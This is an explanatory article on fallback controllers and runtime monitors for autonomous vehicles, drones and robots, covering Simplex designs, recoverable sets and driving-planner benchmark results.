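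Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second and the target speed is 15. The desired gap is then 16 metres. If the actual gap is 32 metres, the following car accelerates at about 1.1 metres per second squared. At 16 metres it roughly holds its speed, and at 8 metres it brakes at about 4.5 metres per second squared. The desired gap also grows when the following car is closing in on the one ahead, so it starts braking earlier.

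The scoring system helps explain why this was enough to win. nuPlan scores each scenario by averaging four marks, weighted 5 for keeping a safe time to collision, 5 for progress, 4 for obeying the speed limit and 2 for comfort. It then multiplies the average by further marks that can reduce it to zero, for example if the car leaves the road or causes a collision with a moving vehicle. A planner that gets full marks on everything else but covers only 90% of the human driver's distance still scores about 97 out of 100. A crash that reduces the score to zero therefore loses as many points as driving this slowly in 32 scenarios.

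PDM-Closed also had several advantages that a car on the road wouldn't have. Dauner and colleagues write that its scoring closely resembles the benchmark's, so it chose plans by nearly the same criteria used to grade them. It received an accurate map and the correct positions of the objects around it, with no sensor errors. In the tests where other traffic could react, those cars followed the IDM too. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), which presents the planner, adds that the driving score depends mainly on short-term actions and much less on consistent long-term planning.

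### Where the two approaches stand in 2025 and 2026

Learned planners have since caught up with rule-based ones on the standard test, but planners that combine learning with rules score highest. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) compares planners on 1,118 standard nuPlan scenarios with reacting traffic and on interPlan, which has 80 harder scenarios with crashed cars, construction zones and jaywalkers.

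| Planner | How it decides | Standard scenarios | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | One car-following rule | 77.3 | 31.2 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules with 15 candidate plans | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | 93.8 | not reported |
| FlowDrive* | Learned, with rules afterwards | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* together | 94.2 | 54.1 |

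GIGAFLOW is the only purely learned planner in the table that beats PDM-Closed on the standard scenarios. It was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator with many other cars learning the same way, without using the human recordings.

Mosaic runs both its planners at every step, rejects any plan that would cause a collision, and follows the best remaining plan. If it rejects both, the car brakes. In interPlan scenarios where crashed cars blocked the road, each planner scored zero on its own, but together they scored 29.8. The planners evidently have different enough weaknesses that one can help when the other is stuck.

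The first row of the table is the most relevant to a fallback that has to be easy to verify. PDM-Closed simulates 15 futures at every step, which is much more to check than IDM's single formula. Falling back from Mosaic to plain IDM would lower the score on the standard scenarios by about 17 points, compared with only 2 for PDM-Closed. The performance lost to a simple fallback therefore depends partly on how much the engineers are willing to verify.

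Some of the remaining weaknesses are specific to PDM-Closed and may not apply to rules in general. *RAD-LAD* (2026) notes that many learned planners still struggle to match PDM-Closed's reliability, but that its fixed choice of lanes limits it in unusual situations. The paper reports that its own planner, which avoids this restriction by changing its route while driving, clearly outperforms PDM-Closed.

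The comparison also changes with the simulated traffic. An IDM car reacts only to the vehicle ahead, so it doesn't respond to a neighbour trying to change lanes. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced these cars with ones trained on real traffic. On a set of hard scenarios, PDM-Closed's score fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while the learned Diffusion Planner's rose from 68.8 to 75.7. On randomly chosen scenarios, PDM-Closed stayed ahead, with 90.6 against 88.5.

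The people who compiled the hard scenarios ran PDM-Closed on 100 candidates of each type and kept the 20 on which it did worst, as Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Planners Meet Reality*. This selection exaggerates PDM-Closed's disadvantage against other planners, though it can't explain why PDM-Closed's score fell when only the traffic changed. The scoring may also be biased, since *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) finds that some nuPlan scores penalise any planner that departs from the human recording, however well it drives.

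These tests all give the planner perfect information about its surroundings. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) removed that advantage by connecting sixteen handwritten planners to the camera-based perception of UniAD, a learned driving system from 2023. In a simulator with realistic images, nine of them scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower. The best scored 41.8 against UniAD's 32.0, but a newer learned system, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios.

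The winning handwritten planner hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner. It had no advantage against cars that steered directly at it, because the forecasts it relied on didn't include the turn. It is also much more complex than a simple rule, since it searches for a drivable path and then runs a numerical optimiser from several starting guesses. Engineers would have trouble proving that such a planner always finishes in time.

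A fallback's behaviour in the worst conditions matters more than its average score. Hagedorn and colleagues tested 14 planners in more realistic traffic, including 30 difficult lane changes from interPlan. All the planners reached their limits there. The learned ones got worse abruptly, while the rule-based ones maintained reasonable basic driving.

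## When do fixed rules break down as conditions change?

Fixed rules break down when conditions no longer match what their designers assumed. A rule can do worse even after a change that looks like an improvement.

### How an improvement can make a rule do worse

*Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (Graham, 1966) studies list scheduling, in which each free machine takes the first ready job on a list. Under this rule, adding a machine, shortening the jobs or removing a requirement that one job wait for another can make the work finish later.

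Harvey Mudd College's *Scheduling Anomalies* gives an example with nine jobs, listed in numerical order. They take 3, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9 hours. Job 9 can't start until job 1 is finished, and jobs 5 to 8 can't start until job 4 is finished. With three machines, the work goes like this:

- **Hour 0:** Jobs 1, 2 and 3 start.
- **Hour 2:** Jobs 2 and 3 finish. One machine starts job 4, and the other has nothing it can do yet.
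- **Hour 3:** Job 1 finishes. Jobs 5 to 8 are still waiting for job 4, so a free machine skips them and starts job 9, which runs until hour 12.
- **Hour 4:** Job 4 finishes. The other two machines do jobs 5 and 6, then jobs 7 and 8, and also finish at hour 12.

With a fourth machine, job 4 starts immediately and finishes at hour 2. Jobs 5, 6 and 7 start then, and the machine that finishes job 1 at hour 3 takes job 8, because it comes before job 9 on the list. No machine is free for job 9 until hour 6, so it finishes at hour 15.

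With three machines, shortening every job by an hour has a similar effect. Jobs 1 and 4 now both finish at hour 2, and the three free machines take jobs 5, 6 and 7. Job 9 can't start until hour 5 and finishes at hour 13.

| Change | Job 9 starts | All work finishes |
|---|---|---|
| None (three machines) | Hour 3 | Hour 12 |
| A fourth machine | Hour 6 | Hour 15 |
| Every job an hour shorter | Hour 5 | Hour 13 |
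| Jobs 5 and 6 no longer wait for job 4 | Hour 7 | Hour 16 |

The original schedule was the best possible, since jobs 1 and 9 must run one after the other and together take 12 hours. But job 9 started early only because nothing else was ready. With job 9 at the top of the list, the work would finish at hour 12, 12, 10 and 12 in the four cases.

Timing the three-machine schedule with every job at its maximum length may not reveal the longest finishing time, because shorter jobs can make the schedule finish later. Under a more general form of Graham's limit from the previous section, when the number of machines changes from m to m′, the new finishing time is at most 1 + (m − 1)/m′ times the old one. With three machines throughout, this factor is again 5/3, so if the test took 12 hours, a 20-hour deadline would be safe however much the jobs shrink.

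### Constants tuned to past conditions

The job list suited one set of conditions, and so do the numbers in many rules. Traffic signals provide some of the best measurements of how such numbers become outdated. A fixed-time plan sets when each light turns green and red in a repeating cycle, based on average traffic at a certain time of day.

In Leicester, engineers recalculated the timing plans for 39 sets of traffic signals after about six years, and peak journey times fell by about 16%. Hunt, Robertson and colleagues (1981), in *SCOOT*, concluded that journey times under an ageing plan grow by 2% or 3% a year, and delay by 4% or 5%. They didn't know whether Leicester was typical, but another authority estimated in a theoretical study that delay grows by about 3% a year.

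Fixed signal plans go out of date because updating them is slow. Hunt and colleagues estimated that an update takes one to two weeks of staff time per junction. *Traffic light optimization with low penetration rate vehicle trajectory data* (Wang, Jerome and colleagues, 2024) reports that engineers in the United States still retime fixed signals only every three to five years. The researchers used location data from a small share of cars to retime signals in Birmingham, Michigan, which reduced delay by up to 20% and stops by up to 30%.

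A new signal plan can also change the traffic it was designed for, because more drivers may choose a road if the plan shortens its queues. In *A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a simulation of central Denver to study this effect and found that demand could vary substantially from day to day even when the plan stayed the same. They propose small daily adjustments instead of occasional large ones.

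A badly chosen constant can make a rule look much worse than it is. *Timing Sensitivity in Actuated Traffic Signal Control* (2026) compared fixed plans of 40, 60 and 90 seconds in a simulated network. In the heaviest traffic, they scored 473, 1,397 and 3,233 seconds on the study's main measure, where lower is better. Signals that responded to traffic beat the 90-second plan by 88%, but beat the 40-second plan by only 18%.

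Unlike an outdated signal plan, which gets worse gradually, an outdated safety constant can fail suddenly. The dot from the first section needs 3.5 metres to stop, and its fallback takes over when the dot is 4 metres from the wall. If the brakes wear until the stopping distance is 3.9 metres, the dot still stops in time, but if the distance grows to 4.5 metres, the dot hits the wall. Normal driving would not reveal the problem, because the planner never brakes.

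### Situations that no rule covers

Fixed rules don't cover some situations at all. Hunt and colleagues note that engineers can prepare plans only for traffic they can foresee, such as on holidays or during football matches. An accident can make every stored plan unsuitable.

*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) introduced interPlan, the set of 80 rare road situations from the previous section, to test this in driving. The car-following rule IDM always stays in its lane, so when something blocked the lane, such as a construction zone or a parked car, it stopped and never got past. It scored zero in every type of scenario with a blocked lane.

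That score is harsh for a fallback, which doesn't have to complete the trip. interPlan gives zero to a car that gets stuck, just as it does to one that causes a crash. Waiting behind a construction zone may be safe, but stopped cars can also block traffic, as Waymo's driverless taxis did at junctions during a San Francisco power cut in 2025.

### Rules that conflict

Rules that are each sensible on their own can also conflict. If a crashed car blocks the lane, a planner can't both stay out of the oncoming lane and keep moving. Hallgarten and colleagues found this conflict in their own scoring rules. They had to remove the penalty for driving in the wrong direction in the accident and overtaking scenarios, because any planner that passed the obstacle would have lost points.

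One remedy is to rank the rules. Patrikar, Veer and colleagues (2024), in *RuleFuser*, use a planner with seven, from most to least important:

1. Avoid collisions.
2. Stay on the drivable area.
3. Obey traffic lights.
4. Obey the speed limit.
5. Move forward.
6. Stay near the planned route.
7. Stay aligned with the route.

The planner can break a lower-ranked rule to satisfy a higher-ranked one, for example by speeding up to avoid a crash. Moving forward ranks above staying near the route, so the car can leave its route to get around an obstacle. If the order of these two rules were reversed, the car might wait at the obstacle indefinitely.

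A fixed ranking of rules settles every conflict between them, but it works only if the same order is right in every situation. If obeying traffic lights outranks moving forward, a car at a light stuck on red would never move.

### How learned planners cope with an unfamiliar city

A learned planner has no explicit list of rules to run out of, but it depends on its training data. RuleFuser combines the seven-rule planner with a neural network that imitates human drivers, and relies more on the rules when a scene is unfamiliar. Both parts assess the same set of possible paths:

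1. The rule-based planner divides a fixed number of votes among the paths, giving more to those that follow the rules better.
2. The network gives each path votes according to how strongly the training data supports it. An unfamiliar scene gets fewer votes in total.
3. The system adds the votes and chooses the path with the most.

Suppose the rules give 80 votes to braking and 20 to continuing, while the network's votes favour continuing by four to one. If the network has 1,000 votes in a familiar scene, continuing wins by 820 to 280. If it has only 50 in an unfamiliar scene, braking wins by 90 to 60.

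Patrikar and colleagues trained one version on driving in Boston and another on driving in Singapore, where people drive on the left, and tested each in both cities. The table shows the percentage of three-second plans that hit another road user, followed by the percentage that left the road.

| Tested in | Network trained in | Network alone | Rules alone | RuleFuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 0.76 / 0.10 | 1.12 / 0.03 | 0.74 / 0.05 |
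| Boston | Singapore | 1.05 / 0.15 | 1.12 / 0.03 | 0.90 / 0.03 |
| Singapore | Singapore | 0.39 / 0.14 | 0.36 / 0.01 | 0.29 / 0.01 |
| Singapore | Boston | 0.59 / 0.45 | 0.36 / 0.01 | 0.34 / 0.01 |

In Singapore, the network trained on Boston data left the road about three times as often as the one trained on Singapore data. The rules don't depend on training data, so their results didn't change with the training city.

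But the rule-based planner had the most collisions in Boston, more than even the network from Singapore. Patrikar and colleagues traced this to its assumption that other road users keep a constant velocity. In one example, it moved off too slowly because it hadn't allowed for the car behind speeding up. Boston's scenes had about 11 other vehicles on average and Singapore's about 3, so there were more chances for the assumption to fail in Boston.

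RuleFuser had the fewest collisions in all four tests. In Singapore, the unfamiliar city, it improved on the network by an average of 38% on a combined safety measure, but the rules alone achieved nearly all of that gain.

The tests also compared plans with recorded traffic, in which the car behind can't brake in response, so some of the collisions might not happen on a real road. Patrikar and colleagues left tests with reactive traffic to future work. RuleFuser is also not a verified fallback, because the network's output can override the rules, including the one against collisions.

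### Which changes hurt which planner

Results from the two cities suggest that moving to a new place mainly harms learned planners, while rules that rely on a simple forecast do worse when other road users behave unexpectedly. Learned controllers for video streaming have also done worse on unfamiliar networks.

Both rule-based and learned planners do worse in rare road situations, but in different ways. In interPlan's 30 lane-change scenarios, IDM and the more elaborate rule-based planner PDM-Closed never crashed or left the road, but they never reached the required lane either. Some learned planners did reach it, though often less safely. Urban Driver reached it in 30% of scenarios but avoided collisions in only 47%.

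More elaborate rules weren't always better. When pedestrians stepped into the road, the simpler IDM scored 66 and PDM-Closed scored 48. PDM-Closed sometimes reacted too late to avoid a collision, and once it swerved around the pedestrians at high speed instead of waiting for them.

A simple rule isn't always safe. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested planners in scenes likely to lead to collisions. IDM, which reacts only to the car ahead, scored 0.51 out of 1 for safety, not far above the 0.43 of the learned Diffusion Planner, which made the most progress. PDM-Closed scored 0.77 for safety.

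Learned planners can improve greatly when their training includes rare situations. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained one entirely in simulation, with randomly generated construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalkers. It scored 70.9 on interPlan and 94.2 on standard driving. *ExecDiffuser* (2026), which learns by imitating recorded drivers, scored 38.4 on interPlan.

TerraZero's result is impressive, but it doesn't show that the planner can handle situations nobody foresaw. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that interPlan's scenes resemble the planner's training scenes. TerraZero's designers had to foresee construction zones to generate them, much as a rule-writer would, but they didn't have to write down what to do in each one.

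### Checking a fallback's assumptions while it runs

A fallback is reliable only while its assumptions hold, so engineers need to write them down and check them during operation. For a fallback that stops a moving dot before it hits a wall, these assumptions would include the dot's stopping distance, a wall that doesn't move and an accurate position sensor.

A regular brake test could check the first of these. If the test showed that the dot now needed 4.5 metres to stop, the monitor could use that figure in the same calculation. It would then select the fallback a metre earlier, and the dot would stop half a metre from the wall. Similarly, a car could compare its forecasts of other vehicles' positions with where they actually went, and leave larger gaps if the forecasts were poor.

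To keep fixed signal plans up to date, South African traffic authorities should record when they last updated each signal, which traffic counts they used and how close the junction was to capacity, according to guidance from SARTSMA. The department that designs the signals must also be told about new roads and developments, so that it can revise a plan before drivers notice a problem.

Rules that cover a wide range of conditions need less frequent revision. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Arterial Management Program* reports that signal timings designed for heavy but uncongested traffic also suit lighter traffic, with little effect on travel time. Four or five such plans can usually cover the whole range of traffic, including future growth. A fallback controller can likewise assume weak brakes and a slippery road from the start, though it will then stop earlier than necessary on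 most days.

### When exceptions make a fallback too complex

Adding a rule for a situation that the existing rules don't cover can work very well. The planner in *RAD-LAD* replans its route and adds lane changes and a large set of paths from recorded driving to PDM-Closed. It also relaxes the rules about driving direction and staying on the drivable area when something blocks the road. These changes raised its interPlan score from 42 to 72, slightly above TerraZero's, and adding a language model raised it to 74.

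The objection to adding exceptions is that each one makes the fallback harder to verify, because it can conflict with any existing rule. Exceptions also create new ways to fail. For example, if the extended planner wrongly detects a blockage, it may treat driving in the oncoming lane as acceptable.

Adding an exception to a fixed rule can bring little overall improvement. Hallgarten and colleagues tested IDM with and without MOBIL, a rule for deciding when to change lanes. In the lane-change scenarios, adding MOBIL raised the share in which the car reached the required lane from 0% to 52%, but lowered the share in which it avoided collisions from 100% to 80%. The overall interPlan score stayed at 31.

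The objection is therefore strong for a fallback but much weaker for the planner, which has to complete the trip and doesn't need the same proof. It also doesn't apply to every change. Updating the dot's stopping distance changes one number but not the rule, so engineers can repeat the proof with the new number.

Sometimes the fallback's normal response would be dangerous in a situation that engineers can't exclude. For example, a car that stops whenever its planner fails must not stop on a railway crossing. Engineers could add an exception that keeps the car moving until it is clear of the tracks, but the road beyond might be full. It would be simpler for the monitor to prevent the planner from entering the crossing until there is room on the other side. The fallback could then drive clear of the tracks before stopping, and wouldn't need a separate rule for a blocked road.

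## How can the fallback be sure of taking over in time?

The fallback can take over in time if the monitor lets the planner act only when the fallback could still recover afterwards, as in the example of the dot and the wall. For a real machine, the hard part is working out which states the fallback can recover from.

### Why a safe state can already be too late

A car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a wall 10 metres away. Its brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second every second, so it needs 18.75 metres to stop. If the fallback can only brake, the car will hit the wall at about 10 metres per second. The car is therefore no longer recoverable, even though it is still safe in the sense that it hasn't hit anything.

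Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable set as the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the system never leaves while the fallback is in control. If the fallback only brakes, a vehicle with speed v and braking rate b is recoverable when the gap ahead is greater than

v²/(2b)

The set depends on the fallback as well as on the machine. A fallback that can also steer might get the car past the wall, which would enlarge the set, but engineers would have more to prove.

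Phan and colleagues also studied an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin makes blood glucose dangerously low, and no controller can remove insulin once it is given. The fallback can only switch off the pump. A patient with normal blood glucose can therefore be outside the recoverable set, because insulin already in the body will keep lowering their glucose.

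### A braking example

Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback takes 0.3 seconds to act, and until then the planner may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. The fallback then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The worst case has two parts:

- **Before the fallback acts:** The car covers 15 × 0.3 + ½ × 2 × 0.3² = 4.59 metres and speeds up to 15.6 metres per second.
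- **While it brakes:** The car needs another 15.6²/(2 × 6) = 20.28 metres to stop.

The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback at a gap of about 24.9 metres. Another tenth of a second of delay would add about 2 metres to that gap.

On a wet road that allows braking at only 3 metres per second squared, the same calculation gives 45.2 metres. If the monitor still uses the dry-road figure, it switches to the fallback 20 metres too late, and the car hits the obstacle at about 11 metres per second (40 kilometres per hour). The dry-road proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover this case because it assumes stronger braking.

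Using the wet-road figure every day would avoid this but would cause needless braking on dry roads, which can also be dangerous. Both figures are also valid only if the sensors measure the gap and the speed correctly.

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, included the delay in a general proof of the Simplex design for drones, which they carried out in a computer proof system at NASA. Their proof treats the planner as a black box. It shows that the whole system is safe if engineers can establish three things:

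1. The system starts in a safe state, and either it passes the monitor's test or the fallback can take over.
2. While the planner is in control and the monitor checks often enough, the system stays safe. Whenever the test fails, the fallback can still take over.
3. Once the fallback has taken over, it keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

In one example, a drone follows another, and the follower's fallback brakes if it gets too close. The proof requires no knowledge of the planner except the limits on the follower's speed. While working on the proof, researchers found that it also requires a limit on the time between checks, which must not exceed the time the follower takes to brake from its highest speed to its lowest.

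### How engineers compute the recoverable set

One formula is enough for the car because only its gap and speed matter. A realistic aircraft model may have 16 variables that affect one another, and engineers usually cannot write down its exact recoverable set. They instead look for a smaller set that they can prove lies inside it. If the smaller set leaves out some recoverable states, the fallback takes over earlier than necessary, which reduces performance but not safety.

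One method uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that the fallback always reduces. Friction likewise reduces the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl, so the ball never climbs higher than its starting energy allows.

Suppose a delivery robot must stay within 1 metre of a line. It is x metres to the right of the line and moving right at v metres per second, with negative numbers for the left. The fallback gives it an acceleration of −x − v, which pulls it towards the line and damps its motion. A suitable Lyapunov function is

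V = 1.5x² + xv + v²

Under this fallback, V falls at a rate of x² + v² until the robot is at rest on the line. Every state with V no greater than 1.25 is within 1 metre of the line. Because V never rises, a robot that starts in one of these states stays within that distance.

These states form an ellipse on a graph of x against v, or an ellipsoid when there are more variables. The monitor only has to calculate V for the predicted state. At x = 0.5 and v = 0.5, V is 0.875, so the planner can continue. At x = 0.8 and v = 0.8, V is 2.24, so the fallback must take over before the robot reaches that state.

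The ellipse leaves out some recoverable states. At x = −0.9 and v = 1, V is 1.315, so the monitor would intervene, although the robot is already heading back to the line and under the fallback would never be more than 0.94 metres from it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that an ellipsoid is always symmetrical, but the true set may not be.

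Reachability analysis can follow such shapes more closely. It bounds the states the system could enter under the fallback and checks that none is unsafe. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a number, x, must stay between −3 and 8. In each step, x either rises by 2 or falls by 1. The fallback makes x fall if it is between 0 and 5, and rise if it is 0 or slightly below.

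If x starts between 0 and 1, it can get as low as −1 and as high as 2. From any value between −1 and 2, the next step leads to a value in the same range. The analysis can stop there because x will stay in that range for as long as the fallback runs.

For a real machine, the analysis tracks sets of states and rounds each one outwards so that no possible state is left out. The rounding errors build up, and after many steps the bounds may include an accident that could never happen. More precise bounds take longer to compute, so engineers usually do most of this work in advance. For a simulated racing car, Maderbacher and colleagues needed about 20 minutes to compute the first recoverable set, but each check by the monitor then took about 10 milliseconds.

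### Black-Box Simplex: checking the backup plan at every step

Computing the set in advance requires a fallback that engineers can analyse. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed this requirement. In their design, neither the planner nor the fallback has to be proved safe in advance, because the monitor always holds a complete backup plan that it has already checked. Each round goes like this:

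1. The planner proposes one command.
2. The fallback adds a sequence of commands to follow it. For a car, the whole sequence might be to accelerate for one step and then brake to a stop.
3. The monitor simulates the sequence. It accepts the sequence only if the system stays safe throughout and ends in a state where it can remain safe indefinitely.
4. If the monitor accepts the sequence, it stores it in place of the old one. Otherwise, it keeps the old one.
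5. The monitor sends the first command of the stored sequence to the machine and removes it from the list.

Suppose the planner now proposes accelerating again, and the simulation shows that the car could no longer stop in time. The monitor rejects the new commands and sends the next command from the old sequence, which is to brake. It does the same if the planner crashes, the fallback gives a bad answer or the simulation takes too long.

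The system is provably safe because it always has a safe sequence available. It starts with one, such as staying parked, and in each round the monitor either replaces it with another safe sequence or continues with what remains of it.

A monitor that rejected everything would also be safe, but useless, so Mehmood and colleagues proved a second result, which they call transparency. The planner always stays in control if its commands are always recoverable, the fallback finds a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence.

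Two simulations tested the design. In the first, 12 robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The monitor rejected the proposed sequence ten times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

The second used a detailed model of F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for drones. Most analysis of that system covers only two aircraft at a time, so the networks were a plausible example of a fallback that nobody should trust completely. The monitor required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet (457 metres) apart.

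| Aircraft | Closest distance with the networks alone | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Unsafe | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on wide detours. Black-Box Simplex improved performance by letting them fly closer to their intended paths. With 15 aircraft, nobody had programmed a traffic pattern, but the aircraft flew in one like a roundabout.

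A margin of half a foot is enough only if the model is exact. The aircraft tests included no errors in position or in the model. For seven of the robots, Mehmood and colleagues also bounded the effects of sensor noise and disturbances, a calculation that took about 2 milliseconds. But a stored list of commands doesn't correct for errors as it runs, so the range of possible positions grows with every step. A fallback that keeps measuring and correcting can avoid much of this growth.

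The check could also take too long to compute. On a laptop, the aircraft simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. At that speed, a single processor could simulate only about 7 seconds of flight for 15 aircraft in the 2 seconds between decisions. If a check doesn't finish in time, the aircraft stay safe by following their stored sequence, but the planner no longer controls them.

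Black-Box Simplex is most useful when a good fallback exists but is too complex to verify. Engineers still have to trust the monitor and its model of the machine. They also need a state where the system can stay safe indefinitely, which is easy to find for a car, since it can park, and harder for an aircraft.

### Returning control to the planner

The monitor can cause rapid switching if it returns control as soon as the state is recoverable again. In the dry-road example, if the fallback brakes for 0.3 seconds, the car is then travelling at 13.2 metres per second, about 20.6 metres from the obstacle, and the monitor's formula requires only 19.9 metres. If the planner gets control back and accelerates, the fallback has to intervene again 0.3 seconds later.

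Besides the risk of instability, this is uncomfortable for passengers and wears out the brakes. Engineers have several ways to prevent it.

One way is to require a margin. Phan and colleagues tested a small rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. At full speed, its fallback takes over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The planner gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The rover needs five steps at full speed to cover the difference, so it can't need the fallback again immediately.

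The monitor can also simulate the planner for a number of steps and return control only if the fallback would not have to intervene. Phan and colleagues used this method for the artificial pancreas. It accounts for what the planner would do, but it requires predicting the planner's behaviour as well as the machine's.

A third method is to keep the fallback in control for a minimum time, called the dwell time. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses it to make sure a robot has settled before the planner takes over again.

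These rules affect performance but not safety, as long as the monitor never returns control in a state that would trigger the fallback again. Slagel and colleagues add this condition to their proof for systems that switch back. A very cautious rule, however, could leave the fallback in control for longer than necessary. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) describes a margin that would guarantee a minimum time between interventions, but uses a less strict one for this reason.

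### Retraining the planner after a handover

A margin doesn't correct the planner, which may make the same mistake when it regains control. In the original Simplex design, a planner that had proposed an unrecoverable command stayed off until a person turned it back on. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex design retrains the planner while the fallback is in control.

The planner keeps proposing commands during this time, but the machine doesn't carry them out. A simulation predicts where each one would have led. The training program heavily penalizes any command that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable set, and rewards the others according to how well they would have performed the task.

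For the rover, Phan and colleagues ran the planner without the fallback from the same 1,000 starting points before and after about 71,000 of these training updates:

| Result | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Proposed an unrecoverable command | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

Three million more samples of ordinary training helped less than retraining, probably because retraining focused on situations where the planner had failed. The artificial pancreas's planner improved even more, proposing an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards.

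These results probably overstate the benefit for a mature planner. The team deliberately undertrained the pancreas planner, and the rover's obstacles were in the same places during training and testing. With eight failures in 1,000 runs, the rover still needs its fallback. Retraining leaves the safety guarantee intact, but it changes a component that certifiers may want to keep fixed.

Phan and colleagues found the penalty essential in a separate test, in which they trained networks to balance a pole. When they replaced each unrecoverable command in the training data with the fallback's command, the networks still proposed unrecoverable commands in every test run. A planner trained only on corrected actions gets no feedback that its own were wrong. When they instead kept the unrecoverable commands in the data and penalised them, the networks proposed none.

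### Enlarging the recoverable set

A larger proven set lets the planner stay in control for longer. Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge theirs while the system is running. In their example, the proven set for a number x runs from −1 to 2, but the planner's choice would take x to 4. The monitor checks that the fallback would bring x from 4 back to 2, which is inside the set, and then extends the set to 4.

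The next request, for 6, fails because the fallback has no rule for a value that high and would let x keep rising past the limit of 8. A repair program then searches for a short sequence of commands that works, here two steps down, and adds it to the fallback. One more repair extends the set to 8.

On the simulated racetrack, each extension took less than a second. That is too slow for many control decisions, but the fallback can drive until the proof is ready. Repairs took much longer. Ten laps took 4 hours on one track and 18 on another, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend making repairs in a simulator before the system enters service. Like a handwritten exception, each repair also makes the fallback more complex.

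Other designs make better use of the fallback's existing abilities. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) stores earlier backup paths, so that a safe route to one of them can also count as a recovery. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates several fallbacks in parallel to find one that would work. Its tests include sudden changes in grip on a motorway, where a single fallback might fail.

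A monitor can also consider switching to the fallback later. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon et al., 2026) compares a method that checks only whether the fallback could take over after the next step with gatekeeper, a method that tries many later switching times. Suppose a car approaches a railway crossing with plenty of room on the other side. The one-step method would make the car brake while it could still stop before the tracks. Gatekeeper could find that the car can follow the planner for three seconds and then stop safely beyond the tracks.

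Kim and colleagues proved that gatekeeper lets the planner keep control in every state where the one-step method does, and sometimes in others. But its guarantee depends on the planner behaving as predicted for those three seconds, which is harder to ensure when the planner is a neural network reacting to camera images.

Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, applied the idea of a recoverable set to a full-size racing car. They computed a tube of states around a trusted recovery path. If the fallback takes over anywhere in the tube, the car's weighted distance from the path shrinks at a guaranteed exponential rate. At a rate of 1 per second, for example, it would halve about every 0.7 seconds. The fallback repeatedly recovered the car from aggressive driving at the limit of its grip in the rain. Engineers need an accurate model of the recovery, but not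 of the aggressive driving, where tyres are hardest to predict.

Jäger and colleagues tested what happens when the model of the recovery is not accurate enough. Their wheeled robot had to stay within 1 metre of a path while the team introduced steering faults. The monitor could start with a fallback that had a larger recoverable set, then switch to one that recovered faster. In simulations based on the same equations as the proof, the monitor had to predict only one step of 0.05 seconds ahead, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path in thousands of runs.

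The real robot did much worse with the same setting. The table shows its greatest distance from the path, in metres, for three levels of curve sharpness.

| How far ahead the monitor predicts | Larger-set fallback | Faster fallback | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 11.44 | 9.46 | 10.82 |
| 0.25 seconds | 1.69 | 2.31 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

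The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and delays in the motors. Predicting further ahead compensated for these effects by making the monitor intervene earlier, but the team found the right setting by trial rather than proof. With a setting of 0.5 seconds, only the two fallbacks combined broke the 1-metre limit. A larger recoverable set lets the planner go closer to the edge, which leaves less room for errors in the model.

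With a setting of 0.6 seconds, the monitor then protected a neural network that had learned to steer from human driving. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path, and the fallback took over about once per run. Three runs are too few to show how reliable it is. The check was fast enough, taking at most 4.13 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond cycle in the earlier tests on curves.

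### Blending the two controllers

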